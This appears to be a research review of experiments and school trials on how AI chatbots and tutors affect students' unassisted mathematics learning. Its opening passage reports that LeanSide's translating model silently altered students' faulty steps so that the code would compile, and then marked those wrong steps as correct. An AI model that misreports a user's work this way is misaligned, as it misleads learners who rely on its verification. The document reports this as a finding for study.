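LeanSide mistranslated only 2% of correct steps but almost a fifth of incorrect ones, where students most needed an accurate translation. The most common cause was a small slip by the student, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express such a product, so the translating model corrected the slip to make the statement compile, and the student's wrong step came back marked as correct. In 11 revisions, students found their mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs. In three cases they missed a mistranslation, usually because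 they were looking at the steps with error messages rather than those marked as correct.

Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know there was Lean code behind the feedback, though reading the code gave them no extra information they needed. "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind," one said. That trust is reasonable only after the student has checked the translation, which LeanSide asks students to do before they submit. Another student complained that the system had confirmed a step without showing why it was true. REAL-Prover similarly warns that students may come to rely on proofs they do not understand.

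Guo and colleagues measured how students progressed while using LeanSide but did not test what the students could prove afterward without it. The proof course at Carnegie Mellon included exams without AI, but its tools did not use Lean. No published study appears to have tested whether students who are given AI-written formal proofs in class learn more or less than students who write their own. A fair test would randomly assign students to one method or the other and then have them all write proofs on paper under supervision.

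## Experiments that give students AI and then take it away

In three mathematics studies, researchers gave AI to randomly chosen participants and later tested everyone without it. The participants were Turkish high-school students in one study, American adults in another, and university students learning to write proofs in the third. In all three, people did better while they had the AI. No tool detectably raised scores on the unassisted test, and in two of the studies people who had used a chatbot did worse on it than people who had not.

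### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem used the same ideas as one of the practice problems. Marks for both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades, which gave them a reason to try.

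Classes differed only in the practice period. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give only hints. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three conditions, as far as the timetable and the supply of laptops allowed.

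These average marks are out of 100 and adjust for differences such as students' earlier grades:

| Resources during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot as well | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor as well | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor made almost no difference. Because the average exam mark was low, the 17% fall is only 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

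The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers assigned about 50 whole classes rather than 1,000 separate students. The margin of error runs from about 3% to about 30%. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes several other analyses that put the loss at between 3.5 and 6.9 marks. The lowest figure comes from the simple comparison of averages that the researchers had committed to before the experiment. All the analyses show a loss, so it is probably real, but 17% is not a precise figure. The margin of error for the tutor result runs from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

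Students did not notice the harm, so a school could not have found it by asking them whether the tools were working. After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with the plain chatbot gave about the same answers as those without AI, even though they had done worse. Those with the tutor thought they had done better than students without AI thought they had, although the two groups' marks were about the same. The tutor group also said they would give up 3.7 more minutes of exam time in exchange for the AI's help than students without AI said they would.

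### Wrong answers or copied answers

The researchers gave the plain chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the message students sent most often, "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only 51% of the time. In 42% of cases it used a faulty method, and in 8% it used a sound method but made an arithmetic error.

The chatbot's faulty methods do not appear to explain why students did badly on the exam. Bastani and colleagues found that these methods clearly lowered practice marks but had no significant effect on marks for the matching exam problems. If students had learned the faulty methods, they should have done worst on those problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as faulty methods did, although arithmetic errors should be easier for high-school students to catch. Both results suggest that students were copying answers without understanding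 them.

The chat records fit this explanation. In the first session, about two thirds of students' opening messages to the plain chatbot were requests for the answer or copies of the question. By the fourth session, students using the guarded tutor most often opened with their own attempt at an answer.

Current models would solve nearly all of these problems, which raises the question of whether a result from 2023 still applies. The researchers' estimates imply that on a problem where the plain chatbot was always right, it raised the practice mark by about 36 points, compared with 14 on average. The estimated exam loss on such problems was still 3.5 points, though the margin of error includes zero. A better model would probably widen the gap between what students hand in and what they can do alone.

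### The tutor also had the answers

The guarded tutor had more information than the plain chatbot, as well as a different manner. The chatbot had only the practice problem, while teachers had also given the tutor a correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor's instructions included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, a note that a student might take the slope to be 2 when it is 2/3, and a suggestion to open with a question about the slopes of parallel lines.

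We therefore cannot tell directly from the experiment whether students did better with the tutor because it held back answers or because it had the correct ones. Having the correct answers seems to explain most of the difference in practice marks. On practice problems that the plain chatbot always got right, the estimated gains were about 36 points with the chatbot and 34 with the tutor. On the exam, the estimates for those same problems were a loss of 3.5 points with the chatbot and a gain of 2.9 with the tutor. This suggests that hints protected learning even when both tools were accurate, but neither exam figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

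A cleaner experiment would separate the effects of the teachers' material and the instruction to give only hints by using four chatbots, one with both, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Using a strong current model would partly separate these effects even without the extra chatbots, because it would rarely need to be given the solution.

Other early evidence on guarded tutors is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026) in which students spent 90 minutes on a programming exercise with a hint-giving tutor, unrestricted ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups got higher marks on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned significantly more. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and that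 students may get around the restriction if another chatbot is available.

AI may help more when it chooses the problems students work on. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Bastani later found that giving students personalized sequences of problems raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. Trials that run tutors for a whole course are a better test of what schools can expect.

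### Fraction problems with a chatbot that is always right

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. To prevent chatbot errors, they gave the model the solution to each problem in advance. They did not instruct it to withhold answers, so a user who typed "answer?" would get the right one at once.

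In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 problems, some with a chatbot and some alone. The problems got steadily harder, from ones like 3/5 + 1/4 to ones like ((1/2 + 1/3) × 3/4) ÷ 2/5. Those with the chatbot then lost access to it without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

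This gap is much less convincing than it looks. The researchers left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all. But someone with a chatbot could solve three practice problems without knowing fractions. The final sample kept 185 of the 191 people assigned to the chatbot, but only 120 of the 163 assigned to work alone. If everyone left out would have solved none of the final problems, including them lowers the average to 55% for the chatbot group and 54% for the other group, which nearly eliminates the gap. That assumption is extreme, but not absurd for people who had solved at most two of the 12 practice problems.

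Liu and colleagues recognized the flaw and ran a second experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded only those who failed an attention check or got all three wrong. Each group lost 41 people. The researchers also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when they removed the chatbot, so that both groups were interrupted.

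The loss shrank but did not disappear. The chatbot group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD. The gap is still about four percentage points if everyone left out of the analysis is counted as solving nothing. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the chatbot group solved 78% and the others 85%. Conclusions should therefore rest mainly on the second experiment rather than on the widely different figures from the first.

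The rise in skipping did not clearly survive. The chatbot group skipped 10% of the final problems and the others 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The claim in the paper's title that AI reduces persistence is thus weaker for mathematics than the claim about performance. (A third experiment, on reading comprehension, did find significantly more skipping as well as lower scores.)

The test favored people who had worked alone, because the first of its three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice in both experiments. Someone who had solved it a few minutes earlier was more likely to remember the method, or even the answer, 11/20, than someone who had copied the chatbot's answer. With only three problems, this could explain a noticeable part of a six-point gap. The advantage still comes from having done the work, but a test with new problems would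 better measure skill with fractions.

The experiment also helps answer a question the Turkish study left open, which is whether its tutor protected learning merely by being accurate. This now seems less likely, because the chatbot in this experiment had correct solutions and no instruction to withhold them, and people still did worse afterward. However, the participants were adults doing fractions for pay, not high-school students.

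### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the chatbot group how they had used the chatbot. Most said they had mainly asked it for answers.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of chatbot group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
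| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| None available (comparison group) | – | 77% | 7% |

The whole loss seems to fall on people who asked for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group. But the researchers let people choose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task or less able to do the harder problems. The difference therefore does not establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful.

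The third row shows that such differences matter. People who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Ignoring a chatbot doesn't improve anyone's fractions, so they were probably more skilled or more motivated from the start. The four groups had scored about the same on three easy problems beforehand, but those were too few and too easy to predict much about who would solve the hard ones.

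Maier and colleagues tested the same idea with random assignment. Among their 704 participants, those with a chatbot could ask it for guidance, an intermediate result or the complete answer to a fraction problem. Between problems, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of a correct answer on a later test without AI by about 50%, which would turn a 60% chance into a 69% chance. Offering more points for using less help changed neither outcome.

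This makes it more plausible that asking for answers causes some of the loss, but doesn't prove it, because a message about people's own learning might also make them try harder on the test. It does show that people can learn more while using a chatbot even if it doesn't refuse any requests.

### A proof course at Carnegie Mellon

Chen and colleagues ran their study in a real course, where students had more at stake and more time to adapt. Of the 308 students enrolled, 153 took part and had usable records. All 153 got both the guarded chatbot and the tool that commented on proofs they had already written, but at different times. The researchers randomly chose 75 students to get the tools after the first midterm, and the other 78 got them after the second. For two homework assignments, only the first group had access.

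Early access raised homework marks by 2.56 points. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, those with early access scored an estimated 2.47 points lower than the others, with a margin of error from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. This is consistent with either no loss or a loss similar to the one in Turkey. It also makes a large benefit unlikely, which is more useful for a university deciding whether to buy such a system.

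Sixteen of the students with early access never used either tool during that period, and students in the other group could use ChatGPT at home. Both would make the two groups more alike and so weaken the comparison. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), also found no difference in the hours that students reported spending on the course, though only about half of them answered both surveys. So there is no sign that the tools simply let students work less.

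Once everyone had access, students who sent more messages to the chatbot did worse on the third midterm. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a mark 3.02 points lower, after the researchers adjusted for second-midterm marks and students' initial confidence. They found no such link for the tool that required an attempt first. The chatbot may have supplied reasoning that students needed to practise. Alternatively, students who were falling behind may have asked more questions, and one earlier exam and a short survey may not have fully captured how far behind they were. Less confident students did use the chatbot more, and each additional point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 39% fewer messages.

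Results from later in the course should lower confidence in the first explanation. Chen and colleagues leave out the final exam, writing that data collection ended at the third midterm for budget reasons, but the 2025 version reports final exam results. The two groups did not differ on that exam. Heavier chatbot use was no longer significantly linked to lower marks, and heavier use of the proof-feedback tool was linked to higher marks. Another version, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), notes that the students who had the tools longest did no worse on the midterms than the others.

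The October paper nevertheless recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. That goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment never compared the two tools. Students received both together and chose how much to use each. Preferring tools that ask students for an attempt first is reasonable on other grounds, but a university would need a trial that assigned the two tools separately to compare their effects.

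The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could mislead students even while withholding answers. One student wanted to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student chose two of the four jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each, which gives 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480 hands. The correct total is 103,776, because the other three cards may share a rank. The chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands more than once, but the method actually missed almost a fifth of the hands with exactly two jacks. A current model would be much less likely to make this mistake, so the same course might get better results today. However, students could also open a current model in another window and have it write a complete proof.

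Students' impressions were again more favorable than their marks. The researchers interviewed 19 students with early access, and 13 said the system had improved their understanding. Several worried about relying on it. "I actually tend to forget a lot of things," one said, because the chatbot made information so easy to find.

### How far the results agree

The studies differ in almost everything except the basic design:

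| | Bastani and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High-school students | Adults recruited online | University students |
| Assigned at random | Classes, to no AI, a plain chatbot or a guarded tutor | Individuals, to a chatbot or none | Individuals, to earlier or later access to two tools |
| Time with the AI | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Part of a 15-minute session | Two homework assignments |
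| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-5, with solutions supplied | GPT-4o and o1-preview |
| Test without AI | Same session | Immediately afterward | Next midterm |
| Effect on that test | −0.19 SD with the chatbot, −0.01 SD with the tutor | −0.20 SD | −2.47 points, not significant |

Two well-run comparisons found a loss of about 0.2 SD from a chatbot that gave answers freely. The exact match is partly luck, since the tasks, tests and people were so different. More importantly, the loss appeared both with a model that was wrong half the time and with one that was always right, so it is hard to dismiss the Turkish result as a problem with an old model.

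The two experiments that found a loss were the shortest, and tested people within the same session. In a real course, students have weeks between homework and exam to notice what they can't do and study it. This could be why the Carnegie Mellon study found no clear loss, but its modest size and its chatbot's instructions to withhold answers could also be reasons.

### Missed practice or lost skill

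A lower score after using AI could mean that people lost a skill they had, missed a chance to improve, or kept the skill but stopped trying. Comparing scores only at the end cannot separate the first two explanations. Suppose that after an hour's work, people without AI score 70 on a test and people with AI score 60. If both groups would have scored 60 at the start, the people without AI improved and the AI users did not. If both would have scored 70 at the start, the people without AI stayed the same and the AI users got worse.

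The Turkish experiment had no matching test of each topic before the practice period, so it cannot show whether the chatbot users lost skill or missed practice. Missed practice is much more likely, because less than 90 minutes seems too short for a student to lose the ability to solve an equation. The students without AI had just worked through a similar problem, while many of the chatbot users had just copied a solution.

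Liu and colleagues tested people beforehand, and those who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower at the end than at the start. The drop may reflect harder problems rather than lost skill, because the problems at the start took one step and two of the three at the end took two or more. People who gained nothing from practice would have scored lower on the harder problems anyway. People who worked alone scored about the same on both, probably because practice made up for the extra difficulty.

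Some of the loss may have come from reduced effort. The chatbot group scored six points lower and skipped three percentage points more of the problems, and skipped problems counted as wrong. If the difference in skipping was not just chance, up to half the gap in scores could come from people who did not try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more trouble than before. The effect might be stronger when nothing depends on the answer, as in their experiment, than in an exam that counts.

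A study of logic puzzles comes closer to an answer because it tested people on the same kind of puzzle before and after some of them had help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults put six objects in order using five clues. The participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then with or without "AI" help for 20 minutes, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that revealed the correct place of one object at a time, for a small deduction from the user's points.

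Every group improved. From start to end, people with no help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This is the pattern we would expect if people with cheap help had missed some practice, since they learned less but still improved. However, the difference between cheap help and no help could easily be chance, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. People who had had cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92.

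Wu and colleagues also found that improvement depended less on how often people asked for help than on how long they worked on a puzzle before asking. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) similarly reports that people who kept thinking while they used AI did better afterward without it. Neither study assigned people to think harder, so the more capable people may simply have chosen to.

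Losing a skill altogether is more plausible for people who already have one and stop using it for months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in several medical centers. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. The drop could be a loss of skill, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random, and other things may have changed in the meantime. The paper also cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found no loss of skill after people stopped using AI.

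The distinction affects how worried a teacher should be. A student who missed practice can catch up by practising, and the loss may not grow from one session to the next. If a chatbot leaves a student 0.2 SD behind on fractions and then 0.2 SD behind on percentages, the student is 0.2 SD behind on a test of both, not 0.4. The gap would grow if later topics depended on earlier ones, as they often do in mathematics. A student who never became fluent with fractions would start algebra at a disadvantage, and might then ask the chatbot for more answers.

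None of the three studies followed people long enough to see whether this happens. Evidence covering several years comes from records of ordinary use, such as data from an online mathematics platform in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) and data from 26,811 Chinese secondary students. Researchers could look for a growing gap in these records, but could not control who used AI.

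## Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities

Three randomized trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors for eight weeks or more as part of ordinary teaching, with mixed results. In Sierra Leone, mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD). In Tennessee, they rose by less than 0.1 SD a year, and students seldom used the tutor. At the University of Maryland, final grades fell by 0.37 SD. The first two trials covered only mathematics, while the Maryland result covers courses in several subjects, including English, mathematics and biology.

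### Lessons built around Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons. Gemini ran in its Guided Learning mode, in which about three quarters of its messages contained guiding questions and only 2% gave a solution outright.

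Teachers planned these lessons and wrote the opening prompts for students to type. In class, they introduced the topic and had students work in pairs at one device, where one typed while the other took notes and helped with the thinking. The teachers then led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups had taken the same one-day training, so the training alone cannot explain a difference between the classes.

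Students in the Gemini classes spent an average of about 15 hours on these lessons, more than the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. On tests written and given by an outside firm, these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true gain could be tiny or almost twice as large.

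Google and Fab AI equate the gain over eight weeks to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so large partly because students in low- and middle-income countries usually progress slowly. The conversion implies that a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who began one SD above the average, but about 0.06 SD for one who began one SD below it. A school could therefore raise its average this way while leaving its weakest students further behind. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold weaker students back.

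Google made the tool and helped lead the trial, with support from Google.org, its charitable arm, and the Gates Foundation. To guard against bias, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the testing firm scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini. But the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, lists no public data, so outsiders cannot easily check the analysis.

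The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the lessons built around it. Working in pairs and discussing the results might have helped without any AI, and so might the excitement of using tablets. A third group of classes doing the same kind of lesson with worksheets would have shown how much the chatbot added. Each school also had a monitor to charge the devices and deal with technical problems, work that most schools would have to do themselves.

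### A tutor that students seldom used in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied middle-school students who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In each of 18 schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Khanmigo, a guarded tutor, was available beside each exercise. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which at 14 of the schools included some mathematics software without a chatbot.

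The program raised scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations in the first school year and 0.08 in the second. Only the second estimate is clearly different from zero, and the two are too imprecise to show that the program improved between years. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in gains between groups of students, but they could have missed moderate ones.

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, chose to "anchor on" a larger figure from this trial, 0.14 SD, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved, but Oreopoulos and Low rightly kept them in the analysis, since dropping the most successful students would have distorted the comparison. In the second year, students in the chosen grades spent only about 61% of their time in the program. Dividing the overall gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives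 about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. This calculation assumes that students got no further benefit after leaving, and 0.14 is too high if they did.

The records of what students typed explain why this trial reveals little about AI tutoring. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student used it on only a third of practice days. Even when students made a mistake in an exercise, the typical student asked for help only 17% of the time. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type:

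| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| Mathematical questions or reasoning | 15% |
| Low-effort replies, such as "idk" | 13% |
| Off-task messages | 9% |

The off-task messages included a request for an essay on the history of pizza. A message containing only an answer may still be a sensible reply, because Khanmigo kept asking questions that called for just an answer. But students seldom described a difficulty in their own words, which would let a chatbot do more than ordinary software with prewritten hints.

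The practice itself can explain the gain, which was about 0.007 SD per hour on Khan Academy. An earlier study by Eames and colleagues (2026), which Oreopoulos and Low use for comparison, found that students using the same website without AI gained 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Students in the program who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more was not associated with greater improvement once Oreopoulos and Low controlled for the number of skills mastered.

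*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in the same district that comes closer to measuring the effect of the AI itself. The researchers randomly varied which of more than 6,000 middle-school students had an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students with the AI were more likely to get the next question right, but their advantage on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most encouraging results when students used the AI while practising each skill until they mastered it, but even these gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had already practised.

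Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the issue is that most students don't use the AI as a tutor. To encourage students to use Khanmigo, Khan Academy set its chat window to open automatically in January 2026, but students did not send more messages. After the main trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start conversations during practice.

The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a poverty research center, paid for the main trial. Khan Academy supplied data and advice about its platform, but Khan writes that it had no part in designing or running the study.

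### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The third trial tested a chatbot that the University of Maryland had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions using each course's materials. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of the instructors to offer the chatbot. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who ran the fraction experiments.)

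In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower. Their recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss of 0.29 SD across all courses, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

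These results are less alarming because few students used the chatbot. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) points out that only about 15% of those with access ever did, and about 40% of these users had just one session. If the whole loss of 0.29 SD fell on the users, their average loss would be about 1.9 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. A few questions to a chatbot could hardly have caused a loss that large.

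The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that grades were lower even for students who had access to the AI tutor but did not use it, which makes this explanation even less likely. Something else must have lowered these students' grades, unless the difference arose by chance.

The instructors may have differed from the start. If a professor who grades more harshly than a colleague teaching the same course happens to get the chatbot, the chatbot will seem to have lowered grades. Random assignment evens out such differences across hundreds of instructors, but it may not with only 15 in each group. The participation figures have a similar weakness, because students complete fewer online quizzes when their instructor sets fewer.

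Offering the chatbot could also have changed the course. Instructors might have put less effort into other kinds of help, or students might have taken the university's chatbot as permission to use other chatbots. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, notes that students also had access to private AI tools. Such changes could have done harm even where hardly anybody opened the university's chatbot, but given the low use, this is a guess.

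The paper's title also suggests more tutoring than students got. The chatbot gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and according to Bartanen, only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work. Most courses had almost no use, and one or two science or engineering-related courses accounted for most of the total.

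The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, had asked for the trial before deciding whether to offer the chatbot to all students, and she is a co-author of the paper. The results were bad for the university's own product, so a wish to promote it probably didn't shape them. "We don't have clear findings from the study," Rice told Palmer, and the university has put the wider release on hold.

### Why the results differ

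The trials differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the different results:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, grades 7 and 8 | Grades 6 to 8, behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Subject | Mathematics | Mathematics | Many, including mathematics |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Courses without the chatbot |
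| Teacher's role | Planned and led each lesson | Supervised individual practice | Made the chatbot available |
| Actual use | About 15 hours in AI lessons | About 11 hours of practice in the second year, with little use of the AI | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome | +0.26 SD on an outside test | +0.02 SD, then +0.08 SD a year on the district's test | −0.37 SD in final grades between sections of the same course (−0.29 SD across all courses) |
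| Who gained or lost most | Stronger students gained more | No clear differences | Students whose parents had not been to college lost more |
| Who ran or paid for it | Google and Fab AI, with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation | University researchers, with foundation and research-council funding | The university's own researchers |

Results were best where teachers built lessons around the AI and worst where many teachers simply switched it on. Khanmigo failed because few students asked for help unprompted, a problem teachers solve when they tell the class to type a question.

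But other studies show that involving teachers is not enough. FutureEd, an education policy center, describes a randomized trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and students of the weaker teachers also scored lower on standardized final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggests that teachers may have used the AI as "a crutch". By contrast, Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Rose Wang and colleagues (2025) in which an AI gave live suggestions to human tutors. The share of students who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained most. Those tutors still had to respond to the student, whereas an AI that writes the lesson plan may let a teacher skip work that would have made the lesson better.

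The effect of an AI tutor probably also depends heavily on what it replaces. Qualified teachers are scarce in much of Sierra Leone, so an ordinary lesson there may be easier to improve on than a small remedial group in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier mathematics software had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. They also cite a trial by Henkel and colleagues (2024) in 11 schools in Ghana, where two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 SD. In Tennessee, many students in the comparison group were already practising with adaptive software, which left less for the new program to add.

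This explanation could also apply to Maryland if the chatbot drew students away from better ways of studying. Students who used it were more likely than others in the same courses to report asking their instructors fewer questions. But so few students used it that this shift cannot easily explain the fall in average grades. The Turkish experiment is firmer evidence that the kind of help matters, because its plain chatbot lowered exam marks while its guarded tutor left them unchanged.

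Age explains less of the difference in results. The students in Sierra Leone and Tennessee were in nearly the same grades, yet the gain in Sierra Leone was about three times the gain in Tennessee's better year. The Maryland students were older, but they also studied different subjects with a different tool and were free to ignore it, so their age may have had nothing to do with the result.

The amount of use explains part of the gap between the two school trials, but probably not most of it. In the second year, Tennessee students gained 0.084 SD from about 11 hours of practice. At the same rate, 15 hours would have produced about 0.12 SD, still less than half the gain in Sierra Leone. The comparison is rough because both estimates have wide margins of error and the Tennessee students spent most of their hours on exercises.

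The benefit of using a tutor more is also easy to overrate. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that can talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But teachers chose which students to give problems to, so use was not random, and those who solved more may have been keener on mathematics. Oreopoulos and Low cite a reading experiment by Robinson and colleagues (2026) in which encouragement from human tutors increased students' use of an AI program but not their achievement.

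The best-supported explanation is therefore that an AI tutor seems most likely to help where a teacher makes it part of the lesson and the teaching students would otherwise get is weak. Researchers could test this in both well-staffed and poorly staffed schools by randomly assigning classes to planned, teacher-led lessons with the AI, the same lessons without it, or the AI without a planned lesson.

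### AI tutors and human tutors

An AI tutor can be better than the usual lesson but still worse than a human tutor. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that AI teaches mathematics quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than one-on-one human tuition. This is consistent with the Tennessee records, in which an accurate tutor was of little use to students who didn't talk to it. A human tutor sitting with a student will usually notice when the student isn't talking.

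An early comparison of written hints, rather than full tutoring, was more favorable to AI. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. The two kinds of hint led to similar learning gains, even though ChatGPT's hints had failed a quality check on 32% of the problems. With about 90 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD. It is now mostly of historical interest because current models make far fewer mistakes and can hold a conversation.

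Human and AI tutors can also work together. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two randomized trials in which AI embedded in live, chat-based mathematics tutoring improved students' results. In one, by Google and the British company Eedi, the AI drafted each reply and a human tutor checked it before the student saw it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, these students did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote every message. That result does not show how students would do without a human checking the replies. The platform also opened the chat whenever a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding, so students did not have to decide to ask for help.

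Because of cost, many schools must choose between an AI tutor and no tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimate the gain from intensive human tutoring at 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, at a cost of several thousand dollars per student. The Khan Academy license cost about $15 per student. With $3,000, a school might give one student a tutor and a gain of 0.3 SD, or give 200 students the software and a gain of 0.08 SD each. The total gain is far larger with the software, but a student who is badly behind may need the larger individual gain. The $15 also excludes the remedial sessions, staff and computers that the Tennessee schools already had. Since ordinary practice probably produced most of the gain, a school might get nearly the same result from good software without AI.

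### Averages across many studies

Wang and Fan (2025) averaged the results of 51 studies in a meta-analysis and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. The journal retracted the paper in 2026 because of a fault in that estimate.

The figure should have looked suspicious from the start. It would move an average student to about the 81st percentile, and it is almost three times the average effect of human tutoring, which Oreopoulos and Low put at roughly 0.3 SD. The retraction means that nobody should rely on this figure, but it does not show that ChatGPT has no effect on learning or harms it.

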